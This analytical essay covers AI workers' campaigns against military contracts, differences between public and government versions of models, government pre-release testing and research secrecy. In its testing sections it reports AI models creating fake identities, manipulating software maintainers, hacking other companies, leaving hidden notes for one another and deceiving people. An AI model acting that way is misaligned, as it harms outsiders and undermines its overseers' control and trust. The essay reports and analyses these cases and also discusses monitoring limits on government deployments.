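In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind in London voted by 98% to seek recognition for the CWU and Unite, which would give the unions a formal right to negotiate. According to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), the members want Google to restore its weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body, let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds, and stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI.

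The 98% is a share of the CWU's members at DeepMind, and the union did not say how many members it had there. People who join a union usually want it recognised. Google pointed out that there had been no vote of the whole staff.

Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily on 20 May but offered talks through the state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) led with the refusal, while CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) called the talks a historic first. By December the employees still had no recognised union and were preparing for a ballot of about 1,200 people. According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), the union will negotiate for all of them if more vote yes than no. The organisers hope that more than half will vote.

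Winning the ballot might not get the employees what they want. Google argues that a union could bargain over pay, hours and holidays but not over which contracts the company accepts. That seems right as a legal minimum, since compulsory recognition in Britain guarantees bargaining only on those three subjects. Google could agree to discuss more. A right to refuse particular projects might be the easiest demand to add because it concerns an employee's own duties. The demand that Google drop a customer would be much harder to win this way.

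British law has also made organising easier by giving unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google has agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

### Why the leverage changed

The table compares the campaigns. The shares are based on total headcounts of about 85,000 at Google in 2018, 140,000 at Microsoft in 2019, 181,000 at Google in 2024 and 187,000 at Google in 2026. OpenAI employs several thousand people, so its share is based on an assumed 5,000.

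| Campaign | Demand | Signers or participants | Share of workforce | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract; never build warfare technology | More than 4,000 | 4.7% | Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI weapons; it dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| Microsoft, Army headsets, 2019 | Cancel the contract; stop developing weapons | More than 100 | 0.1% | Microsoft refused |
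| Google, Nimbus sit-ins, 2024 | End the contract | About 50 people fired | 0.03% | Google kept the contract |
| Google and OpenAI, joint letter, 2026 | Refuse mass surveillance and killing without human oversight | About 800 at Google and 100 at OpenAI | 0.4% at Google, 2% at OpenAI | OpenAI signed, then narrowed its terms on surveillance; Google signed in April |
| Google, classified work, 2026 | Reject all classified work | More than 600, later about 1,000 | 0.3%, later 0.5% | Google signed |
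| DeepMind London, union bid, 2026 | Restore the weapons pledge; a right to refuse projects | 98% of voting CWU members, number unknown | Unknown share of about 1,200 | Ballot still to come |

The petition against the Maven contract, the one clear win, had the most signers, both in number and as a share of the workforce. But that contract was also by far the cheapest to give up, so the result doesn't show that signatures from 5% of a workforce are enough and 0.5% are not.

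A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage has always come from making a project cost more than it is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that each resignation costs a company $1 million in hiring and delay. A dozen resignations would cost $12 million, more than the few million dollars that Maven brought in. It would take 200 to match the $200 million ceiling of a July 2025 agreement, and thousands if refusal also led to a supply-chain risk designation, which Anthropic expected to cost it billions of dollars. On these assumptions, employees as angry and as ready to quit as those in 2018 would no longer have enough leverage.

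Employees' influence also depends on how hard they are to replace. Former and current Google staff told Nolan that layoffs and automation have weakened theirs. Steinhorn, however, reports that DeepMind's researchers are scarce, that the company worries about losing them and that the laboratory has had no layoffs in years. Both accounts can be true, because most of Google's 187,000 staff could not stop the next Gemini model by leaving, while a few hundred DeepMind researchers might at least delay it. This suggests that a campaign inside DeepMind needs far fewer people than one across Google. That may change, and DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

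In their 2018 letter, Google employees rejected Microsoft's and Amazon's work on Maven as a reason for Google to take part, saying that Google's history and reach set it apart. In 2026 the Pentagon already had other suppliers, so a refusal by Google would have done it little harm. But competition also makes it easier to resign, since a DeepMind researcher who objects to military work can find a well-paid job elsewhere.

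Firings and restrictions on speech make organising riskier. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said the company learned from that protest and shut down its internal social network and many internal mailing lists. Liguori told Breese that managers deleted her links to news articles about Nimbus that contained the word "genocide", which they considered aggressive language. About a third of the first 580 people who signed the April letter asked to stay anonymous for fear of retaliation. Anonymous signatures still count towards the total, but they put less pressure on managers, who can't tell whether a signer is a star researcher or a new recruit.

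Secrecy may matter most in the long run. Google was customising software for Maven, so employees could find out what it did and object to it. Gemini is a general-purpose model that thousands of people have improved for other reasons, and the military uses it on networks those people cannot see. Liguori's grid project had nothing to do with weapons, yet she felt implicated. Employees in her position can object to the contract in principle but can no longer point to a particular use and ask the company to stop it.

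Events at Microsoft in 2025 show that knowing how a customer uses a technology can change what a company does. Employees had protested for more than a year against its business with the Israeli military, and the company had fired several of them. Then the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, found support for parts of the report and cut off some services to the unit. On a classified American network, reporters would probably not learn of such a use, and the company would probably not be able to check it.

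### What surveys of AI workers found

Surveys can reach people who would never sign a letter. The best known is *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues. In 2019 they contacted people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them, about 17%, responded. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They were less opposed to other military uses, particularly logistics, and had little trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest.

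In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, published a survey of 160 AI professionals in American industry. Most were positive or neutral about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, and they were more willing if the project had a humanitarian purpose.

Much of the difference comes from the wording. A Pentagon-funded project could be a tool for routing disaster relief, while a lethal autonomous weapon is about the most objectionable military use of AI, so the same person could easily accept the first and oppose the second. The samples also differed, since Zhang and colleagues included many academics outside the United States, for whom the American military is a foreign one.

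RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022) surveyed software engineers at three Silicon Valley companies, graduates of leading computer science departments and Defense Department staff about a range of uses of AI. All three groups were comfortable with many military applications. They differed over lethal force, which made about a third of the Silicon Valley engineers uncomfortable. These results fit fairly well with the petitions, since protesters have objected to targeting and surveillance far more than to payroll software. Google has also faced little visible staff opposition over the unclassified GenAI.mil.

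All three surveys were conducted before ChatGPT was released, and none asked about an any-lawful-use clause, which permits both disaster relief and targeting under one contract. A worker who objects to only one of the permitted uses might support or oppose such a contract. The surveys are therefore better evidence of which uses AI workers object to than of how they would react to the contracts their employers have now signed.

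### Staff who favour defence work, and staff who stay silent

Some people at frontier AI companies want to help the armed forces. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers in a new Army Reserve unit, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer.

They can make a serious case. An elected government will use AI in war whether or not a particular engineer helps, so the engineer can at best affect how well it works, and a more accurate system may kill fewer bystanders. Refusing can also remove the people who care most about safety. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor at Oxford, told City AM that with Anthropic gone from the Pentagon's systems, "the most safety-conscious actor" was out of the room. Similarly, when employees resign over safety, they leave the work to people who worry less about it. Liguori told Breese that she had tried to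 stay and raise awareness because she saw value in fighting from the inside.

Employees who favour the contracts have little reason to start a petition, because management already agrees with them. A company can therefore receive a thousand signatures against a deal and none for it even if most of its staff approve.

It is also a mistake to count everyone who didn't sign as a supporter. After Google's April letter reached a thousand signatures, about 186,000 employees had not signed it, including people who had never heard of it, were afraid to sign or did not care. Estimating opposition from the letter requires knowing what share of opponents signed, which the letter does not show. If one in 20 signed, there were 20,000 opponents, or 11% of the company; if one in 100 did, there were 100,000, a majority.

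A petition about layoffs gives a rough idea of how few employees sign any petition. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a letter asking Google for protection against layoffs, a cause that most employees presumably support. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026), 4,500 employees signed. That is 2.4% of the workforce, which makes the 0.5% who signed against classified work look less negligible, though the layoff petition had a union's organisation behind it and carried less risk of seeming disloyal.

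Signatures also depend on which issue the organisers pick. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists the AI company employees who, as of 28 July 2026, had signed a public statement of that name about the pace of AI development. The statement had 330 signers from OpenAI, about three times as many as the joint letter on military use, and 191 from Google, about a quarter as many as the letter. OpenAI's staff may worry more about the speed of AI and Google's more about war, but it is at least as likely that each campaign spread through a different set of friends and colleagues.

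An anonymous ballot of the whole workforce would avoid most of these problems. The DeepMind vote comes closest, but it is a vote on whether to recognise a union. Employees may vote yes because they want better pay, or no because they dislike unions, whatever they think of the Pentagon.

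## What happens to safety practice under government work

Google employees who opposed the classified contract argued that the company could not check how the military used Gemini. A developer's safety practice includes checking use, training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers, testing it and publishing the results. A developer can do all of this for its public products but drop some of it in government work. The best evidence on whether that happens concerns Anthropic, because its lawsuit put the details on record.

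### Claude and Claude Gov

Anthropic protects the public version of Claude in three ways, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Lin ruled for the company. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs live safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes block it, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. The government did not dispute this description or the court's account of Claude Gov, the version for national security customers.

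Claude Gov probably refuses less than the public model, though the evidence is indirect. Lin attributed the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to the agency's use of the commercial model, which makes sense only if Claude Gov would have answered. Refusing less is not necessarily less safe, because a public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous viruses, while Anthropic often cannot tell whether a stranger does.

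The safeguards that run during use differ more clearly. On Claude Gov, a monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score and records it, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the tool cannot block anything or change the model's answer. If an analyst asked public Claude for profiles of thousands of Americans who attended a protest, a safeguard might stop the request or alert Anthropic. On Claude Gov, unless the model itself refused, the request would go through and a high score would be logged. The usage policy still forbids mass surveillance, but the people who could notice a breach work for the government or its contractors.

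Anthropic cannot see the prompts either. Biddle reports that Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. Amodei said he did not know.

Cloud providers and the Pentagon also do the final testing before the military uses a new Claude model. They check its security, give it prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its behaviour with that of baseline models and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback. This has advantages, since the military knows its own tasks best and does not profit from selling the model. But a buyer mostly wants to know whether the product does the job, and may not look for the dangers that worry a developer.

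The Pentagon has also sharply reduced its efforts to test major weapons systems and assess risks to civilians, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Those cuts may not have affected the teams that evaluate language models, but they make it harder to assume that the Pentagon will replace every check a vendor gives up.

### OpenAI's classified deployment

OpenAI described a different arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after it signed its classified contract. It wrote that other developers had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's later findings about Claude Gov's live safeguards fit that criticism fairly well.

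OpenAI said it would keep its own technical safeguards. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, smaller models that check requests and answers. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI says this lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its limits.

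If that account is accurate, the Pentagon's version of OpenAI's models has better live monitoring than Claude Gov, and OpenAI can see more of how the military uses it. But OpenAI published the account while customers and employees were criticising the deal. The contract passages it quoted cover permitted uses, and none of them gives the company control over its safeguards, though the redacted "System Oversight" section might.

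The cloud-only rule would keep OpenAI's models off a drone that has to choose targets after losing its connection. It does less to restrict a weapon with a working data link, or a model in a data centre that picks targets for other software to act on. The contract partly addresses those cases by barring the model from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

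OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when they signed it, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published passages give a version date only for the directive on testing autonomous systems. Elsewhere they refer to "applicable law" or name statutes without specifying a version. A court might accept OpenAI's reading, but the wording could also be read to include later changes.

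It is also unclear what happens when a safeguard blocks a lawful request. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safeguards, while the contract lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes. If a classifier did this during an operation, each side could point to a promise that supported it.

The table compares the safeguards on public models with those on the two versions for the state.

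| Safeguard | Public models | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests | Probably fewer refusals | OpenAI says it supplies no models without safety training |
| Live monitoring | The developer scans use and can block it | A tool scores prompts but cannot block them | OpenAI says it runs and updates its own classifiers |
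| Usage policy | Full policy; the developer can close accounts | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic cannot enforce technically | All lawful purposes, with limits partly tied to existing law |
| Developer's view of use | Usage records | No direct view | Cleared staff, who may see only part of the use |
| Published test results | Usually a public report on safety tests | The Pentagon and cloud providers hold the results | OpenAI's announcement mentions none |

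### The request for fewer refusals

An amended version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, contains a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates". Biddle also obtained a separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI agreed to that version. OpenAI says it rejected this wording in a draft and that the Pentagon removed it before signing.

The government's statements conflict. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. The Intercept had also requested only signed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. These facts make the explanation that this version was a draft somewhat less convincing, though government lawyers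 do sometimes misread contract files. The Pentagon could settle the question by releasing the version it says both sides signed.

It is hard to judge how dangerous the clause would have been, because a refusal rate includes both justified and mistaken refusals. Suppose a model refuses 50 of every 1,000 requests from military users, 45 by mistake and 5 because the request is harmful. A developer could cut the rate to 5 in 1,000 by correcting the mistakes, which would make the model more useful and no less safe. It could reach zero only by also answering the five harmful requests. A contract that requires the lowest possible rate rewards both changes equally. If the Pentagon only wanted to avoid episodes like the one at the CDC, it could have asked for fewer mistaken refusals.

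### Testing before release

Government work also affects the models that the public uses, mainly through testing before release. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, was already testing models under voluntary agreements with developers. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave security agencies their own channel, a voluntary window of up to 30 days for models designated by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). As printed in the Federal Register, the order lets a developer ask for a decision while a model is still under development, and the government uses classified benchmarks to measure the model's hacking ability. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get the model next, partly to protect critical infrastructure. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

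This gives defenders a head start. A model that can find an unknown flaw in hospital software can find it for an attacker as easily as for the hospital, so the fix needs to be in place before everyone gets the model. But the benchmarks measure only hacking ability, so a model below the threshold could still help someone make a biological weapon or deceive its own developer.

Commercial pressure affected the length of the window. An early draft of the order allowed up to 90 days and companies wanted 14, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, reportedly called the president to warn that the measure would slow innovation. The final figure was 30 days, closer to what the companies wanted than to the draft.

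The order rules out mandatory licensing, but the government had other ways to hold back a model. In June it used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on stronger security before allowing their release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Later that month it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). A developer invited to volunteer that summer had good reason to think that refusing could delay its model by more than 30 days.

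The administration finished the detailed framework in August but kept it confidential, so outsiders know its contents only from people who have seen or heard about it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that show state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. Officials told companies to submit models close to launch instead of early versions. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, and the developer's employees would have limited access to them.

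Limiting employees' access could matter a great deal because companies use unreleased models internally, and an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But by the time a developer submits a nearly finished model, employees may already have used it for months. The restriction also gives a developer a reason not to volunteer, because it would lose much of the use of its best model for up to a month while its competitors kept theirs.

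The framework appears to exclude models with openly published weights. That leaves out the Chinese models that most worry US officials, although their developers would be unlikely to volunteer anyway. Testing before release arguably matters more for open models, because a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes a promise that the companies' tools will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Trump also said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety. An executive order he signed that day replaced the term "artificial intelligence"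 with "super intelligence" in government use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

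The accord's most useful promise is probably that the companies will work with independent auditors, who will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. These audits could catch a model that hacks another company against its developer's wishes, but they would not catch a problem the customer had ordered. For example, an auditor could find that a model designed to refuse almost nothing works as intended.

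### What government testers can find

Government testers know things companies are not allowed to know. A company without access to nuclear weapon designs cannot write a good test of whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The NSA knows more than any developer about how foreign hackers work and which government systems are vulnerable to them. An agency that tests several companies' models can also compare them on the same tasks, and it loses no revenue if a release is late.

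Cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute showed in July 2026 that government testing can reveal important things about AI models, but can also go wrong and affect outsiders who had not agreed to take part. In the tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. According to Nolan, the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. It is now adding network controls and live monitoring.

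Testing a powerful model without its safeguards is risky whoever does it, and companies' own testing has failed in the same way. Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company's systems during a test, after an outside testing firm misconfigured the environment and gave the model internet access.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection to the American arrangement. Under the June order, the director of the NSA both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access to the most capable models.

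The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The centers already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. They rely instead on government sponsors, often the Pentagon, so they would be a good check on honest errors by the NSA but a weaker one if the Pentagon's own wishes were the problem.

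This is a real concern because the NSA also spies on foreign networks, and a model that is good at hacking is useful to it as well as dangerous in other hands. Its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). OpenAI's military contract excludes the NSA unless the two sides sign a new agreement, yet the agency could receive OpenAI's next model for testing before almost anyone else. The order calls for requirements on how the government may use submitted models, which could keep testing separate from espionage if officials write and enforce them well.

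Cooperation on safety can also suffer when a company falls out with the government over something else. After Trump ordered agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, paused work it funded that used Anthropic's models. It also sent the company stop-work orders. The court's order does not describe the work, which may have been unrelated to safety testing. But few agencies are better placed to judge whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

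### OpenAI's pause and its shelved model

Developers sometimes restrain themselves without a request from the state. On 20 September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also reviews a model before staff can use it and again before release.

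In the same weeks, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) cites a report that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

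The pause did limited harm to OpenAI. It lasted 11 days, and the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, two to six weeks after it had planned to release the model it shelved. That delay is about as long as the government's 30-day window. A company that can accept such a delay for its own tests could probably accept one for the NSA's, particularly if its competitors had to wait too.

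OpenAI had held a classified military contract for seven months when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so working for the Pentagon had not stopped it from holding back a public model. Its own tests also caught faults that the government's hacking benchmarks were not designed to find. The decision is a weaker example of spontaneous caution, because it followed a summer of embarrassing incidents. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face hack to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The company's major pause came more than four months later.

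It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the Pentagon. The company says it does not supply models without safety training, but it has not said whether a classified version must pass the same alignment tests as a public one. A model that deceives its users would be at least as dangerous in a military headquarters as in an office.

### Does state work weaken safety practice?

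The evidence better fits a split between government and public models than a general weakening of safety practice. Anthropic gave up blocking and directly seeing use on Claude Gov but kept both on the public version. OpenAI says it kept both in its work for the Pentagon, but nobody outside can check this, and it accepted looser terms of use than Anthropic wanted. Government reviews probably made some public releases safer, since officials had Anthropic strengthen the security of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release. There is little sign that military contracts made any developer's public models less safe.

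A split between government and public models could still weaken safety practice for the public ones later. Engineers who learn to build a model that refuses less could use the same method for a bank or a foreign government. Government work could also improve the safety of public models if cleared researchers found a failure on a military network and fixed it in every version, but secrecy makes this less likely.

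Commercial pressure can loosen safeguards without any government involvement, which makes all of this harder to interpret. Large business customers also dislike vendors reading their prompts, and some buy access on terms that limit what the developer keeps. Part of the difference between Claude and Claude Gov might therefore arise with any large, secretive customer. It is harder to explain in this way why the developer has no means to intervene.

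OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, well before its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. The change may have been a response to government demand for AI or to the company's need for revenue, which are hard to separate when the government is offering the revenue. Contracts can also encourage caution. In August 2026, after models had broken into other companies' systems, technology companies pitched safety ideas to Washington to keep their federal contracts, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

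The hacking incidents are another confounder, because they pushed companies and the government towards caution at the same time. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and the midterm elections were weeks away. OpenAI's pause, the shelved model and the White House accord all came within ten days of one another, so it is risky to credit any of them to closer state ties.

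The safeguards on the models the Pentagon used also changed when it moved most of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, even if no company altered its own practice. If OpenAI's description of its classifiers is accurate, some of that work may have moved from a model that nobody at the vendor could monitor to one that the vendor's staff can.

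## What secrecy does to research and oversight

Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's account of its classified safeguards, and Anthropic cannot see how analysts use Claude Gov. Secrecy can also slow research. The best measurements of that effect come from inventions the US government kept secret during the Second World War.

### Inventions ordered secret in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress authorized the Patent Office to withhold patents and forbid inventors to disclose their inventions if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. From 1941 inventors who broke these secrecy orders risked two years in prison. Four agencies, including the Office of Scientific Research and Development, reviewed applications, and the Patent Office issued an order if any one of them recommended it. Inventors could not appeal. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patents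 filed during the war. In cryptography and radar, the orders covered more than half of applications in the peak years.

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), Daniel Gross, who also co-wrote the studies of the OSRD, used these orders to estimate how secrecy affects later research. He identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. He measured follow-on invention by whether later patents cited these patents as related work.

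Officials tended to choose important inventions for secrecy, so secret patents later received more citations than ordinary ones, and a simple comparison would make secrecy look good for research. To avoid this problem, Gross used differences in how long patents were kept secret. The Patent Office lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945, so an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with open ones from the same field and filing year, then checked whether the earlier secret patents did worse in this comparison than the later ones.

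Among firms without contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely ever to be cited than those filed in 1940, after adjustment. Patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such pattern, so the kind of invention that worried officials probably doesn't explain the result. The shortfall in citations appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years later and then faded. Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-up work for a time without permanently ending any line of research.

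Gross found no detectable effect for OSRD contractors, and the effect disappears when all patents are taken together. Contractors may differ because they could ask permission to share secret inventions with other firms in the war effort.

Secrecy also changed which fields firms worked in. Relative to their records in the early 1930s, firms whose wartime applications in a field were all ordered secret were 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in the late 1940s than firms with hardly any ordered secret. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Some firms may have kept inventing and stopped applying for patents, but Gross thinks research itself fell, because small firms reacted much more strongly than large ones, which would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

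The secrecy orders seem to have kept technology hidden. New technical words from secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only from 1945. In Du Pont's product catalogues, almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

The contrast between contractors and outsiders is the most useful finding for AI. Developers inside a government program could probably learn what they needed from officials and other cleared companies, while universities, small developers and independent safety researchers would lose access. The size of the effect is harder to apply. Gross could not estimate the total loss to invention because the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing fast both before and after the war. A gap of three or four years would also span several generations of AI models.

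### Two laws that could reach AI research

The wartime power survives in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which limits each order to a year, lets agencies renew it and gives inventors a right of appeal. Officials now use the power sparingly. Between 2005 and 2015 they issued orders on 1,171 of 5.8 million applications, about one in 5,000. In 2012 the government considered extending the orders to economically important inventions, and industry groups objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information and drive research away from the patent system.

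The Invention Secrecy Act covers only inventions in patent applications. A developer that keeps a training method as a trade secret files no application for it, so the law would mostly affect companies willing to publish their methods.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covers information about making or using atomic weapons and producing the material for them. This information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, unless the government releases it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Under ordinary classification, an official has to decide that a document is secret, and the government has to own, produce or control the information.

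In 1979, Howard Morland, a journalist with no access to secret documents, worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions from public sources and interviews. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print his article, but a federal judge blocked it under the Atomic Energy Act. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information, so no higher court has decided whether the act can bind a private citizen who works out a secret independently.

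A language model that combined public sources into a weapon design would be doing what Howard Morland did for his 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb, but faster. Under the government's reading of the Atomic Energy Act, a developer that tested its model's nuclear knowledge and got a good answer would have created restricted data. This is a practical reason for developers to leave the most sensitive nuclear tests to the state.

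Neither law covers AI research in general. Congress would have to pass a new law to make frontier training methods secret from their creation. The 1946 act suited a field in which the government owned the plants and paid most of the experts. In AI, a student who found a better training algorithm could break a law like that without having seen a secret.

### The truce between cryptographers and the NSA

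Academic cryptography is the closest precedent for a compromise. Governments did most of the serious work on codes until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later three researchers at MIT devised RSA, which became one of the most widely used encryption methods.

The NSA had reason to worry, because strong public codes would make foreign messages harder to read. In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society that papers at a coming conference might violate arms-export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. In 1978 the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by inventors in Seattle. Protests led the government to withdraw both orders within months.

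Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then asked for talks, and the American Council on Education set up a study group that included academics and the agency's general counsel. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers would decide whether to make them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm research.

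The arrangement avoided conflict mainly because it required little. The NSA objected to few papers, and publication made RSA available to the world. In early 1987 the Army obtained a secrecy order on an identification method that the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir and two colleagues had already presented in public. The government withdrew the order within days, reportedly with the NSA's help.

In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing a national encryption standard discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They built the standard to resist it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the technique secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it independently in 1990, and IBM confirmed four years later that it had known. The secrecy protected users of the American standard and kept the technique from hostile governments that had not found it. But it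 also left other cipher designers unaware of the attack, and FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987, was badly vulnerable to it.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

The discoveries of 2026 resemble IBM's case more than the academics'. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

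The government had made the first announcement. On 2 December, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA and two other federal bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They described no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics, and the two companies say the new weaknesses do not affect these methods.

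Knowledge of the weaknesses has spread unevenly. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his firm had been briefed and could not share all the details. According to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, he advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two methods behind most web traffic and card payments, could be at risk. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) relays a report that the findings stop short of breaking a standard used in online finance. Prince's advice and this report can both be right, since a method can have a weakness without being broken. But a hospital or small bank has only these hints when deciding how much to spend on new systems.

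The secrecy is easier to defend here than in most cases, because the public knows what to do without knowing why. The discovery has also had one outside check. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed it as new and valid after a US briefing, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

Because the NSA also spies on foreign networks, it could gain from keeping a weakness secret. Its public call to replace the older systems is good evidence that it did not keep this one secret indefinitely. But the companies withheld the dates, so outsiders can't tell how long officials knew before they warned anyone. The joint statement also doesn't specify who would decide if a company wanted to publish and the government objected, whereas in 1981 the author had the final say.

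### Rules that only some companies have read

The June executive order deliberately made part of the testing regime secret. Under the Federal Register text, officials share the results of their classified hacking tests with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer could learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning why. Nondisclosure requirements also apply to the government's access to models, which makes sense because a company would not hand over an unreleased model without them.

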